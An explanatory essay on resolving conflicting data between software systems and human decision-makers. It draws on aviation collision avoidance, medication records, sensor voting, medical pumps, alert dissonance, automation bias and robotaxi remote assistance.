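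A controller can see traffic further away than TCAS can and can also order turns, so TCAS does not always have the better information. The argument for giving it precedence is that its two units have already coordinated opposite manoeuvres, using data about a second old, and a controller who intervenes doesn't know what those manoeuvres are. But the protection depends on both crews following the same rule, and the Boeing's crew died even though they did what ICAO would now require.

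## How far can machines settle such a disagreement themselves?

When two TCAS units both select a climb, a rule based on their identification numbers immediately decides which aircraft climbs, because either choice is acceptable as long as the aircraft move in opposite directions. Disagreements caused by outdated data are harder to settle because one source is wrong, and the software has to work out which one or find an action that is safe either way.

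### Timestamps

A timestamp records when something happened to a piece of data. In the stopped omeprazole example, the clinic's software received the change at 09:01, while the pharmacy's list dated from 23:00 the night before. A program could compare those two times and choose the clinic's entry without any medical knowledge.

Keeping the value with the latest timestamp works only if timestamps show how old the data is. Suppose a nurse weighs a patient at 08:00 and enters the weight at 11:00, and a nightly transfer copies it to a second system at 23:00. If the second system stamps data on arrival, the fifteen-hour-old weight will appear new and replace one measured at 20:00. A timestamp added on sending would have had the same flaw on the Cambrian line, where new messages carried old data.

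When two computers exchange timestamped data, as cars do when they share their positions, the timestamps can be compared only if the computers' clocks agree. A sender can avoid this problem by numbering its updates. A receiver that gets update 9 right after update 7 can detect that update 8 is missing, even if its clock is wrong. But the numbers don't show how old an update is, and they can't be used to compare updates from different senders.

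Even a correct timestamp shows only which entry is newer, and the newer entry can be wrong, as it was for the patients in Columbus whose orders nurses had cancelled by accident. An old entry can also be as reliable as a new one, for example if a doctor recorded a penicillin allergy in 2015 and confirmed it with the patient yesterday. Software can take this into account only if the record has a separate field for the date of the last check.

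### Time-outs

When a value changes gradually, engineers can calculate the age limit for a time-out from the error they are willing to accept. If an aircraft gains 25 feet every second and its altitude display is allowed an error of at most 100 feet, the display must drop any reading more than four seconds old.

An entry in a medication list becomes wrong all at once instead of drifting like this. The omeprazole entry is correct until the doctor stops the drug. A one-hour limit would have prevented the pharmacy's software from using its outdated list at 10:00. But the software gets updates only at 23:00, so the limit would block every patient's list from midnight until the next update, including the great majority that were still correct. The pharmacy would have no working interaction checks for 23 hours a day. It needs faster updates, which a time limit can't replace.

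A short limit can also cause false alarms when messages go missing. Suppose a sensor sends ten messages a second and the network loses 1% of them at random. A receiver that stops using the data after two missing messages in a row will stop about every 17 minutes. If it waits for three, it will stop about every 28 hours. Real networks often lose several messages together, so false alarms would probably be more frequent.

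If a system sends messages only when something changes, as the Cambrian line's Operation thread did, engineers can add a heartbeat, a regular message that confirms the sender is working. The heartbeat has to come from the part of the software that does the actual work, because other parts may keep sending messages after that part has stopped, as they did on the Cambrian line.

Warnings can go out of date as well. According to the FAA's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013), cockpit alerts must disappear when the condition behind them no longer exists. But if the data feed fails while an alert is on, the system cannot tell whether the condition has ended, so it must either keep a warning that may be outdated or remove one that may still be right.

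### Why sending updates more often can make them older

Age of information is the time since the newest update a receiver holds was generated. If a control centre's latest position for a train dates from 11:59:58, the age at noon is two seconds. The age grows by one second every second until a newer update arrives, then drops to the time that update spent in transit.

Sending updates more often might seem to keep the age low, but Kaul, Yates and Gruteser showed in *Real-time status: How often should one update?* (2012) that it can have the opposite effect. In their basic model, a source generates updates at random moments. A link transmits them one at a time, first come, first served, and each transmission takes a random length of time. The link can transmit μ updates per second on average, and ρ is the fraction of that capacity the source uses. The average age is:

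(1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1−ρ))

When the formula is multiplied out, the first term is the average transmission time, the second is the average gap between updates, and the third comes from updates waiting in the queue. The third term grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The table gives the average age for a link that can transmit ten updates per second.

| Updates generated per second | ρ | Average age |
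|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.10 s |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 s |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.02 s |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 10.0 s |

The data is old at one update per second because updates are rare, and almost as old at nine per second because each update waits behind earlier ones. The best rate is about 5.3 per second, which leaves the link idle nearly half the time. Raising the rate from five to nine to get fresher data would make the data almost three times as old.

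One remedy is to abandon an update as soon as a newer one is ready. In the same model, this removes the third term and reduces the average age at nine updates per second to 0.21 seconds. This works for a vehicle's position, because the latest position makes earlier ones unnecessary, but it would be dangerous for prescriptions. An order to start naproxen does not replace an order to stop omeprazole, and if the link discarded the earlier message, omeprazole would stay on the pharmacy's list.

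The formula describes an idealised link and gives only an average. A system whose data is 0.35 seconds old on average may sometimes hold data that is two seconds old, so it needs a time-out based on the oldest data it can safely use.

### Choosing between a map and a camera

Suppose a car has a stored map of speed limits and a camera that reads signs. On ordinary roads, 2% of the map's entries are out of date and the camera misreads 5% of signs. In roadworks, 30% of the map's entries are out of date. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the two kinds of error are independent. The table shows the results for 10,000 signs, excluding cases where both sources are wrong.

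| | Ordinary roads | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Map out of date, camera right | 190 | 2,850 |
| Map right, camera wrong | 490 | 350 |
| Total disagreements | 680 | 3,200 |
| Share in which the map is out of date | 28% | 89% |

A rule that always favoured the map over the camera would be right in 72% of disagreements on ordinary roads but only 11% of those in roadworks. A rule that always favoured the camera would be right in 28% and 89% respectively. Neither rule works in both places, because the source with the lower error rate is more likely to be right, and the map's error rate depends on where the car is.

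The car could favour the map on ordinary roads and the camera in roadworks, but it would have to detect when it had entered roadworks. If it relied on the map for this, it would apply the wrong rule wherever the roadworks were newer than the map. It could instead use the camera to detect cones and barriers. However, the camera may misread more signs in roadworks, where temporary signs can be dirty or badly placed. If the camera misread 20% of the signs there, the map would be out of date in only 63% of the disagreements.

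Timestamps could help. If 2% of speed limits change each year, a map entry has a 5% chance of being out of date about two and a half years after the survey. From then on, the camera would be the better choice, so the system could stop favoring the map on a date calculated for each entry.

The choice of speed should also depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the map lists a limit of 50 km/h and the camera reads 30 on an ordinary road. The map is probably right, but driving at 50 through a 30 zone could kill someone, while driving at 30 in a 50 zone usually causes only a short delay. If the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, the car should slow down whenever the lower limit has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. A 28% chance is well above that. On a motorway, the lower limit may come from an exit-lane sign, and sudden braking is dangerous too. The same reasoning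 could then favour the higher limit.

### When there is no clear rule for precedence

Sometimes both sources are right, and the software still needs a rule for which one takes precedence. *Design and Evaluation of an Integrated Avionics Alerting System* (Dorneich, Ververs and Good, 2001) reproduces a pilot's report of a departure from New York's LaGuardia airport. The aircraft was climbing through cloud when its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the crew to descend at more than 2,000 feet per minute. The aircraft came out of the cloud 900 feet above the ground, and a separate ground-proximity system began to announce "too low, terrain". For a while, the crew heard that warning and "descend, descend" at the same time. The pilot resumed the climb, deciding to risk a collision with another aircraft because continuing to descend would certainly have meant hitting the ground.

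Dorneich and colleagues, who worked at Honeywell, treat both alerts as valid, so this conflict did not come from outdated data. The two systems had no shared way to rank their warnings. They proposed a combined system that would rank alerts before the crew heard them. The first level would cover dangers that need a response within 60 seconds, the second would cover problems that could affect the flight within ten minutes, and the third would cover anything further off or less certain. Both LaGuardia alerts needed a response within 60 seconds, so the designers would also need a rule for ranking terrain against traffic.

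Software can weigh the evidence in each case instead of following a fixed order. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a preprint, tested such a design on alerts from patients monitored at home. Several specialist agents assessed different explanations for an alert, such as a loose sensor, physical activity or a medical problem, and another agent then decided whether to suppress or escalate it. In four of the 16 wrongly escalated alerts that the study examined, the sensor had no fault flag and the agents disagreed about a borderline blood-oxygen reading, between 88% and 97%. Overall, the errors clustered where the origin of the data gave no reason to favour one agent, or where a reading was close to a threshold.

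In these 16 cases the system at least erred towards raising an alert, but this leaves people to judge the hardest cases, where the software could not resolve the conflict.

### Acting without deciding which source is right

Software can mark data as unreliable without deciding which source is right. *Use of Dempster-Shafer Conflict Metric to Detect Interpretation Inconsistency* (2012) applies this idea to a map built from sensor readings and divided into small cells. Dempster-Shafer theory is a way of combining uncertain evidence. For each cell, it divides the weight of each sensor's evidence among "occupied", "empty" and "unknown". If one sensor gives 0.8 to "occupied" and another gives 0.7 to "empty", the conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the second sensor has no information, all its weight goes to "unknown" and the conflict is zero. The measure therefore distinguishes contradictory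 evidence from missing evidence, whereas a simple average of the two sensors would blur the difference.

The study tested 11 ways of using this measure to label each cell "suspect" or "normal". One of them ignored small patches of conflict as probable noise. The researchers set the thresholds by trial and error, so other sensors might need different ones. Like any comparison between sensors, the method misses errors that all of them share.

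A vehicle with suspect data can look for a plan that works whichever source is right. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) describes a car approaching an obstacle on a two-lane highway while a second car comes up behind it in the other lane. The first car's radar shows the second car moving fast, but its lidar, a laser scanner, shows it moving slowly. The first car doesn't need to determine which sensor is right if it can stay in its lane and wait until the second car has passed.

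The conflict matters if the first car wants to pull out after a fast car but ahead of a slow one. No single plan then suits both possibilities, so Damm and colleagues have the cars exchange more and more information until one does:

1. The cars share observations. The second car reports that it is travelling fast, and the first car gives this report more weight than its own sensors.
2. They share plans, if observations are not enough. The second car might still brake, so the first car asks whether it will.
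3. They share goals. The second car may agree to keep up its speed because that helps the first.
4. They agree which goals to give up. Avoiding a collision comes first, and in the researchers' example the second car's wish to drive fast outweighs the first car's wish to change lanes immediately.

This order limits how much private information each car has to reveal. Damm and colleagues tried the method in a small case study with prototype software. They analysed the conflict only at a single moment, so the method does not yet cover a report that was true when the second car sent it but is false by the time the first car pulls out.

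### Voting among three sources

With three sources, software can follow the majority. If each source is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong at once about 0.7% of the time, so voting would cut the error rate to about a seventh.

The benefit disappears if two sources share a feed. Suppose the pharmacy and a hospital ward both copy their medication lists from the same nightly file, and the clinic keeps its own list. The two copies always agree, so they win every vote, and the result is wrong whenever the file is wrong, which is still 5% of the time. At 10:00 in the omeprazole example, the two stale copies would outvote the only correct list. A third source can make things worse, because software comparing just one copy with the clinic's list would have exposed the conflict, while a two-to-one vote hides it.

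Designers can keep copies of one file from outvoting other sources by tracing each source to its origin and giving all the copies a single vote. But independent sensors can also fail together. An Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, in November 2008 during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, found that water had entered two of the three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. The water froze in flight and held both sensors at the angle they had measured during cruise. Because the two frozen sensors agreed, the flight computers rejected the third, which was working.

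The crew then slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its automatic protection against stalling, the loss of lift that occurs when the angle is too steep. The frozen sensors prevented the protection from working, and the crew lost control. The BEA also criticised the decision to improvise this demonstration at low altitude. The two sensors' values were outdated data, because they had been correct until the water froze. A time-out would not have helped, because the sensors kept sending new messages with the same old angle. A check for readings that stayed constant while the aircraft's speed changed might have detected the fault.

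### Safe states and permissions that expire

If software cannot resolve a conflict, it can fall back to a safe state. That state must actually be safe, and the system must be able to reach it without the suspect data. A train can usually stop, but a robotaxi that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Leaving the safe state can also be dangerous, as it was when trains on the Cambrian line started moving again after the restart.

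Some medical pumps are safest when stopped. Hospital patients in severe pain may use a pump that delivers an opioid when they press a button. Too much of the drug can stop their breathing, so a computer could monitor their blood oxygen and send the pump a stop command if the level falls. But if the network fails, the command never arrives and the pump keeps running.

In *Toward patient safety in closed-loop medical device systems* (2010), Arney, Pajic and colleagues studied how to keep these systems safe when communication fails. One solution is for the computer to send the pump permission to run instead of a command to stop. Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds and the computer renews it every 10 seconds while the patient's oxygen level is normal. If the network fails, the pump stops by itself within a minute. The permission has to be short enough to allow for the drug already in the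 body, which keeps acting after the pump stops.

This arrangement can still fail if the computer bases a new permission on an old reading. Suppose the oxygen monitor stops updating and the computer keeps using its last normal value. The pump will receive a new permission every 10 seconds while the patient's breathing gets worse. To prevent this, each permission should expire a fixed time after the measurement was taken, not after the computer sent the permission. A dropped network connection causes the opposite failure, in which the pump stops and leaves the patient in pain. This is less dangerous but still matters.

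An insulin pump can't safely stop for long. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and without any they can become dangerously ill within hours. But a pump that delivers too much can lower their blood glucose enough to cause unconsciousness. Automated insulin systems adjust the dose using a glucose sensor under the skin, so they need a fallback for when its readings stop.

The user guide for Insulet's Omnipod 5 insulin pump describes one solution. If the pump has received no glucose readings for 20 minutes, it switches to a limited mode. Every five minutes in this mode, it compares the rate the user programmed for that time of day with the rate the automated system has adapted from past doses, and delivers the lower one. If the programmed rate is 0.8 units an hour and the adapted rate is 1.1, the patient gets 0.8.

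The rule stops the pump from giving more than the programmed rate when it can't measure the result. Both dangers remain, because the pump cannot respond if the patient's glucose rises after a meal, or cut the dose further if it falls. The pump also switches only when readings are missing. If the sensor keeps sending plausible but wrong values, the pump stays in its normal mode.

Insulin systems can also use commands that expire. OpenAPS is a system that people with diabetes built for themselves. In its published design, a small computer repeatedly sets a temporary insulin rate on an ordinary pump for 30 minutes at a time. If the computer fails, the last temporary rate expires and the pump returns to the rate programmed by the user. Unlike the opioid pump, which can stop when its command expires, the insulin pump has to keep delivering.

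### Removing contradictions at the design stage

Designers can also look for contradictions before they install a new system. In *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems*, Kuchar (1998) describes several that can arise when two systems monitor the same danger. One may issue an alert while the other does not, one may raise its estimate of the danger while the other lowers it, or one may order a climb while the other orders a descent.

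A difference in timing can be deliberate. Kuchar gives the example of two ground-warning systems on the same aircraft. The newer one, which uses a stored terrain database, is meant to alert before the older one, and pilots learn to expect that order. An error in the database could cause the older system to alert first, and pilots might then doubt a correct warning.

Kuchar considered several ways to keep such systems from conflicting. Designers could switch one off whenever the other is in charge, but the danger level might appear to drop at the handover because the second system calculates it differently. They could assign each aircraft nearby to only one of the systems, although the two might still order opposite manoeuvres to avoid different aircraft. Or they could let one system give orders and the other only information. Kuchar noted that designers had little data for choosing among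 these options. Switching one system off also removes a backup, as happened when Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking.

Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, developed a mathematical method for finding contradictions, which they call dissonance. They describe a situation by measurable quantities, such as distance and speed, and work out which combinations trigger each system's alerts. The two main causes of dissonance they identify are differences in logic, where the systems apply different rules to accurate data, and sensor error, where a measurement is wrong.

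In a hypothetical example, an aircraft has two alarms for aircraft ahead. A time alarm sounds when a collision is less than 20 seconds away, and a distance alarm sounds when the gap is less than 500 metres. If the gap is 400 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, the collision is 40 seconds away, so only the distance alarm sounds. If the gap is 1,000 metres and closing at 100 metres per second, the collision is 10 seconds away, so only the time alarm sounds. Both alarms have perfect data, but they disagree because they use different rules. An analyst can use the two thresholds alone to find every combination of distance and closing speed at which they disagree.

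Accounting for sensor error requires calculating probabilities. Suppose the true gap is 520 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, so neither alarm should sound. If the distance measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 metres, it will be below 500 metres about 16% of the time. In those cases, the distance alarm will sound while the time alarm, if its data is accurate, stays silent.

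Many contradictions are harmless. *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. Avoidance and mitigation* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) identifies the dangerous ones using backward reachability analysis, which starts from the disaster and works backwards to the situations that could lead to it. Suppose the pilot acts only when both alarms sound and needs 8 seconds to avoid a collision. If the distance alarm sounds at 500 metres and the gap is closing at 100 metres per second, the pilot has only 5 seconds. Working backwards from the collision shows that the alarm sounds too late at any closing speed above 62.5 metres per second.

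Song and Kuchar suggest remedying the disagreement by changing either the alert thresholds or how the operator responds. In the example, if the gap never closes faster than 100 metres per second, a distance threshold of 800 metres would give the pilot the necessary 8 seconds. But at 10 metres per second, the alarm would sound 80 seconds before a possible collision, often needlessly. Alternatively, the airline could train pilots to act on the first alarm, though this would lead to more unnecessary manoeuvres.

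Outdated data has the same effect as a sensor error, although it is not one of the two main causes in this scheme. If the distance reading is two seconds old and the gap is closing at 100 metres per second, the true gap is 200 metres smaller than the reading. The improved alarm, set to 800 metres, would sound at a true distance of 600 metres, 6 seconds before impact. To keep 8 seconds of warning, the designers would have to raise the threshold to 1,000 metres or get fresher readings.

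A contradiction can also arise from the response to an earlier alert. In *Initial efforts toward identifying aviation alerting system dissonance*, Song and Kuchar (2003) examined TCAS together with Airborne Conflict Management, a system then under development to help pilots avoid other traffic. They found that in some arrangements of the aircraft, a pilot who acted on an alert from the new system could trigger an undesirable TCAS order. Song's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, works out conditions that the new system's manoeuvres would have to meet to avoid this.

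These results come from mathematical models, not from observed reductions in accidents. The method also requires the analyst to know both systems' rules, which separate vendors may not disclose. It is much easier to apply to two alarms and a few quantities than to a hospital's 200 or so alert rules. If either vendor later changes a threshold, someone has to repeat the analysis.

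## Why are people asked to decide, and how well do they do it?

When software cannot settle a conflict, its designers usually leave the decision to a person, such as a pharmacist, a pilot or a remote worker who advises driverless cars. Some also rely on people to make up for a known weakness in the software. On the Cambrian line, for example, signallers had to compare a screen with a printed list.

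### What a person can add

A person can find out things that neither system has on record. If the clinic's software lists omeprazole as stopped and the pharmacy's lists it as active, the pharmacist can ask the patient whether she still takes it. Pilots can use what they see out of the window and hear on the radio, which TCAS can't. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, cite a survey in which pilots said they sometimes ignored TCAS because they could see the other aircraft or knew from radio traffic what its crew intended.

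People can also do things that the software cannot. When a Waymo robotaxi struck a schoolchild in Santa Monica, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US. The child reported minor injuries.

Sometimes a person has to weigh two dangers that no designer ranked in advance, as the pilot leaving LaGuardia did.

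Finally, employers and courts can hold a person responsible for a decision, which may make them more careful. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, cites a flight-simulator experiment in which people relied less blindly on automation when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

### Which conflicts need a person

Designers can weigh many harms before a conflict happens, as in the rule that a car should slow down if it might be in a 30 km/h zone. A regulator can hold a company responsible for such a rule, just as it can for an employee's decision. Facts are harder to establish in advance, so a person is most useful when they can learn something in the time available that could change the decision.

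When two TCAS units both select a climb, a person doesn't need to decide, because the units' precedence rule already resolves the conflict safely. When the two medication lists differ, a pharmacist should ring the doctor about the naproxen, but doesn't need to ring about an antihistamine that is safe whichever list is right.

A person who can consult only the outdated data adds a delay and little else, as happened with the missing prednisone at Veterans Affairs.

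### How pilots respond to alerts

TCAS allows a pilot five seconds to react to an order. If the pilot spends another five seconds checking whether the order makes sense, the aircraft loses about 125 feet of vertical separation, at the 1,500 feet per minute that TCAS assumes.

Pritchett and Hansman's longer report, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, describes simulator tests of aircraft landing side by side. If one strays from its path, the other has little time to avoid it. Pilots did not follow the commands of a modified TCAS in over 40% of cases. TCAS still reduced how often aircraft came too close, but this happened more often when pilots did not follow its commands. In a survey published in 1993, which the researchers cite, pilots had deliberately not followed 24.7% of TCAS commands.

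These figures predate the 2003 rule that TCAS takes precedence over a controller, so they don't show how often pilots depart from TCAS orders today. They also count only the pilots whose actions differed from the order. A pilot who checked an order before obeying it would not be counted, even if the check took several seconds.

Pilots and software disagreed partly because they judged the danger differently. Pilots tended to react when the other aircraft entered a strip of airspace between the two approach paths. A prototype from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a more accurate criterion, a danger zone that changed shape with each update on the other aircraft.

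Pritchett and Hansman tested whether displaying these criteria would make people's reactions match the alerts more closely. Twelve people took part, none of them airline pilots and three with no flying experience. They watched a traffic display and had to indicate when the neighbouring aircraft was turning towards them, but they did not have to follow the alerts. One version of the display showed only the traffic, one added the strip and one added the MIT zone. The alerts could follow the strip, follow the MIT zone or be switched off. Each person flew four scenarios with every combination of display and alert setting, for a total of 36 runs per person.

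Without alerts, people reacted according to whichever criterion the display showed. When the alerts were based on the strip, people reacted closer to the time of the alert if the display showed either criterion than if it showed neither.

The experiment also tested a conflict between two machines, in which the alert used the MIT zone but the display showed the strip. People's reactions then matched the timing of the alert least closely. People reacted fastest when the alert and the display both used the MIT zone, but reactions to the MIT alerts varied too much for these differences to be statistically significant. Even with the MIT zone on the display, people did not consistently react well enough to avoid a collision.

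Airlines could instead require pilots to obey every alert. Pritchett and Hansman warn that this would discard the pilot's knowledge and might slow reactions. They prefer to display the information and thresholds behind an alert so a pilot can check it quickly, but they acknowledge that some alert rules are too complex for this.

### Why doctors override drug alerts

Doctors usually have more time than pilots, but get far more alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. In studies that assessed these decisions, expert reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The ranges also differed by type of alert.

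| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides considered appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The studies covered different hospitals and patients and used different criteria, which probably explains much of the spread. Many of the alerts that doctors dismiss are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't by itself mean that doctors are careless.

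Some doctors said they overrode a warning because the patient's medication list was out of date or the allergy information in the record was inaccurate. An override lets the order go ahead, but the next doctor will get the same warning unless someone also corrects the record. Some doctors indicated that they would do so by removing an allergy the patient didn't have.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78.2%) over three years. The alerts concerned drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. The researchers examined 289 of the overrides and judged 85 (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had dropped below the drug's threshold only temporarily. A doctor who knew that a low reading came from a passing illness would have had a good reason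 to ignore the alert, but the other 204 alerts deserved more attention.

Doctors seem to override a larger share of alerts when they get more of them. Those with 20 or fewer kidney alerts overrode 70% on average, while the 40 doctors with more than 20 overrode 90.5%. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to frequent alerts, but the doctors with more alerts may also have had different patients.

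In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* classified 158 of 496 overridden drug interaction alerts (32%) as inappropriate overrides. The most common risks in those cases were a sharp fall in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to some drug combinations. In 44% of all the overrides, the doctor had selected "will monitor as recommended" as the reason, which protects the patient only if someone does the monitoring.

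### Why people trust a wrong answer

People can also trust a machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that researchers have mostly found better overall performance with decision support but have often overlooked the new errors it can introduce.

A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

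| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment used a simulated AI product with an error rate set at 30% in the main part of the test, so the results don't show how often such mistakes happen in practice.

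There is some evidence from real diagnoses that clinicians sometimes accept a computer's mistakes. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly classified as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors relied too heavily on a language model's diagnostic advice, even when it was wrong.

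All these experiments involved a single adviser. People might examine two contradictory outputs more carefully, because the contradiction shows that something is wrong. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a case in which noticing a contradiction did not prevent an error. A patient was due to receive Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but the screen of the automated dispensing cabinet listed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that this differed from the patient's medication record but trusted the screen, and the patient received diltiazem. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

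People are least likely to catch such errors when the system has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Outdated data often creates these conditions. For example, an alert may work for years until a code changes and it stops appearing. The doctor then sees an empty screen, which usually means the order is safe.

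Adding a second person may not help. In another flight-simulator experiment that *Check the box!* cites, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when instructors had explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. Verification still requires an independent source of information, which the Cambrian signallers did not have.

### How remote workers help robotaxis

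A driverless car has nobody on board to settle a conflict, so it can send a request to a remote worker. In early 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, questioned seven companies about this practice. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the workers generally don't steer or brake. They give guidance, approve a manoeuvre or clarify what the car has detected, and the car's software remains responsible for driving. Tesla's workers, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars needed help.

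Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per worker. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. Only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

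The workers' view of the road is always slightly out of date. Waymo reported to Markey's office a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US workers and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Suppose a picture takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, the worker studies it for eight seconds, and the answer takes another 250 milliseconds to return. When the answer arrives, it is based on a picture that is 8.5 seconds old. Most of that delay is the worker's thinking time, so a faster network would make little difference.

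The companies assured Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous or outdated advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This safeguard depends on the car's own perception, which may be why the car requested help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the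 waiting cars added to the congestion.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times. The number of cars may have been lower, because a car that stopped twice would count twice. City officials said at a hearing in March 2026 that an emergency dispatcher had waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder hotline (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Waymo knew of 62 stalled cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two that first responders had to move.

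A Waymo manager told the hearing that the location of its remote workers had made no difference. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not sharp, though, because the software determined how many requests the workers received. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer checks, and by improving its staffing for major incidents. The company did not tell the hearing how many workers it had added.

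### When requests arrive faster than answers

If a fleet sends 100 requests a minute to 30 remote workers who can each answer two a minute, the workers answer 60 and the backlog grows by 40 every minute. The table shows how long a new request waits if the workers answer the oldest requests first.

| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 400 | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
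| 30 minutes | 1,200 | 20 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2,400 | 40 minutes |

The delay continues after the surge ends. If requests fall to 20 a minute after half an hour, the workers will need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog. They will also need a new picture from each car, because the scene may have changed since the car sent its request.

The company would need 50 workers to answer 100 requests a minute. Even then a queue would form, because requests arrive unevenly and the workers would have no spare time to catch up. A data link that runs close to its capacity has the same problem.

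Reducing the number of requests is often easier. If the cars could settle half the cases themselves, the original 30 workers would receive 50 requests a minute and could keep up. A worker who confirms that the power is out in a district could also send that fact to every car there instead of answering the same question at each junction.

Average workload is a poor guide to how many workers a company needs. Waymo (2026) reports over 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute. If each ride produced one request, and each of Waymo's 70 workers could answer two a minute, they could handle more than three times the average load. But a power cut makes many cars send requests at the same time. An outdated map or alert rule can also produce many requests at once, as the database fault in Boston did with antiplatelet alerts. It is better to correct the shared fault than to ask thousands of people to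 judge its effects one by one.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote workers can also make mistakes when there is no surge. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. State law requires other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

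The car then sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The software had made the right decision before it requested help, and the worker's answer reversed it. The car also failed to reject the wrong answer, despite the companies' assurances to Markey. His office said a slow connection might have given the worker outdated information. A delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain the mistake, since the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its request. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

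On 17 November 2025, two months earlier, Waymo had finished updating its software to prevent such incidents. A year later, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so it is too early to say how many involved a remote worker.

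### What the person needs in order to decide

Someone who has to settle a conflict needs to see both outputs and the age and source of the data behind each. In the omeprazole example, the pharmacist's screen could display the following.

| | Clinic's software | Pharmacy's software |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen order | Warning | No warning |
| Omeprazole | Stopped | Active |
| Data last updated | 09:01 today | 23:00 yesterday |
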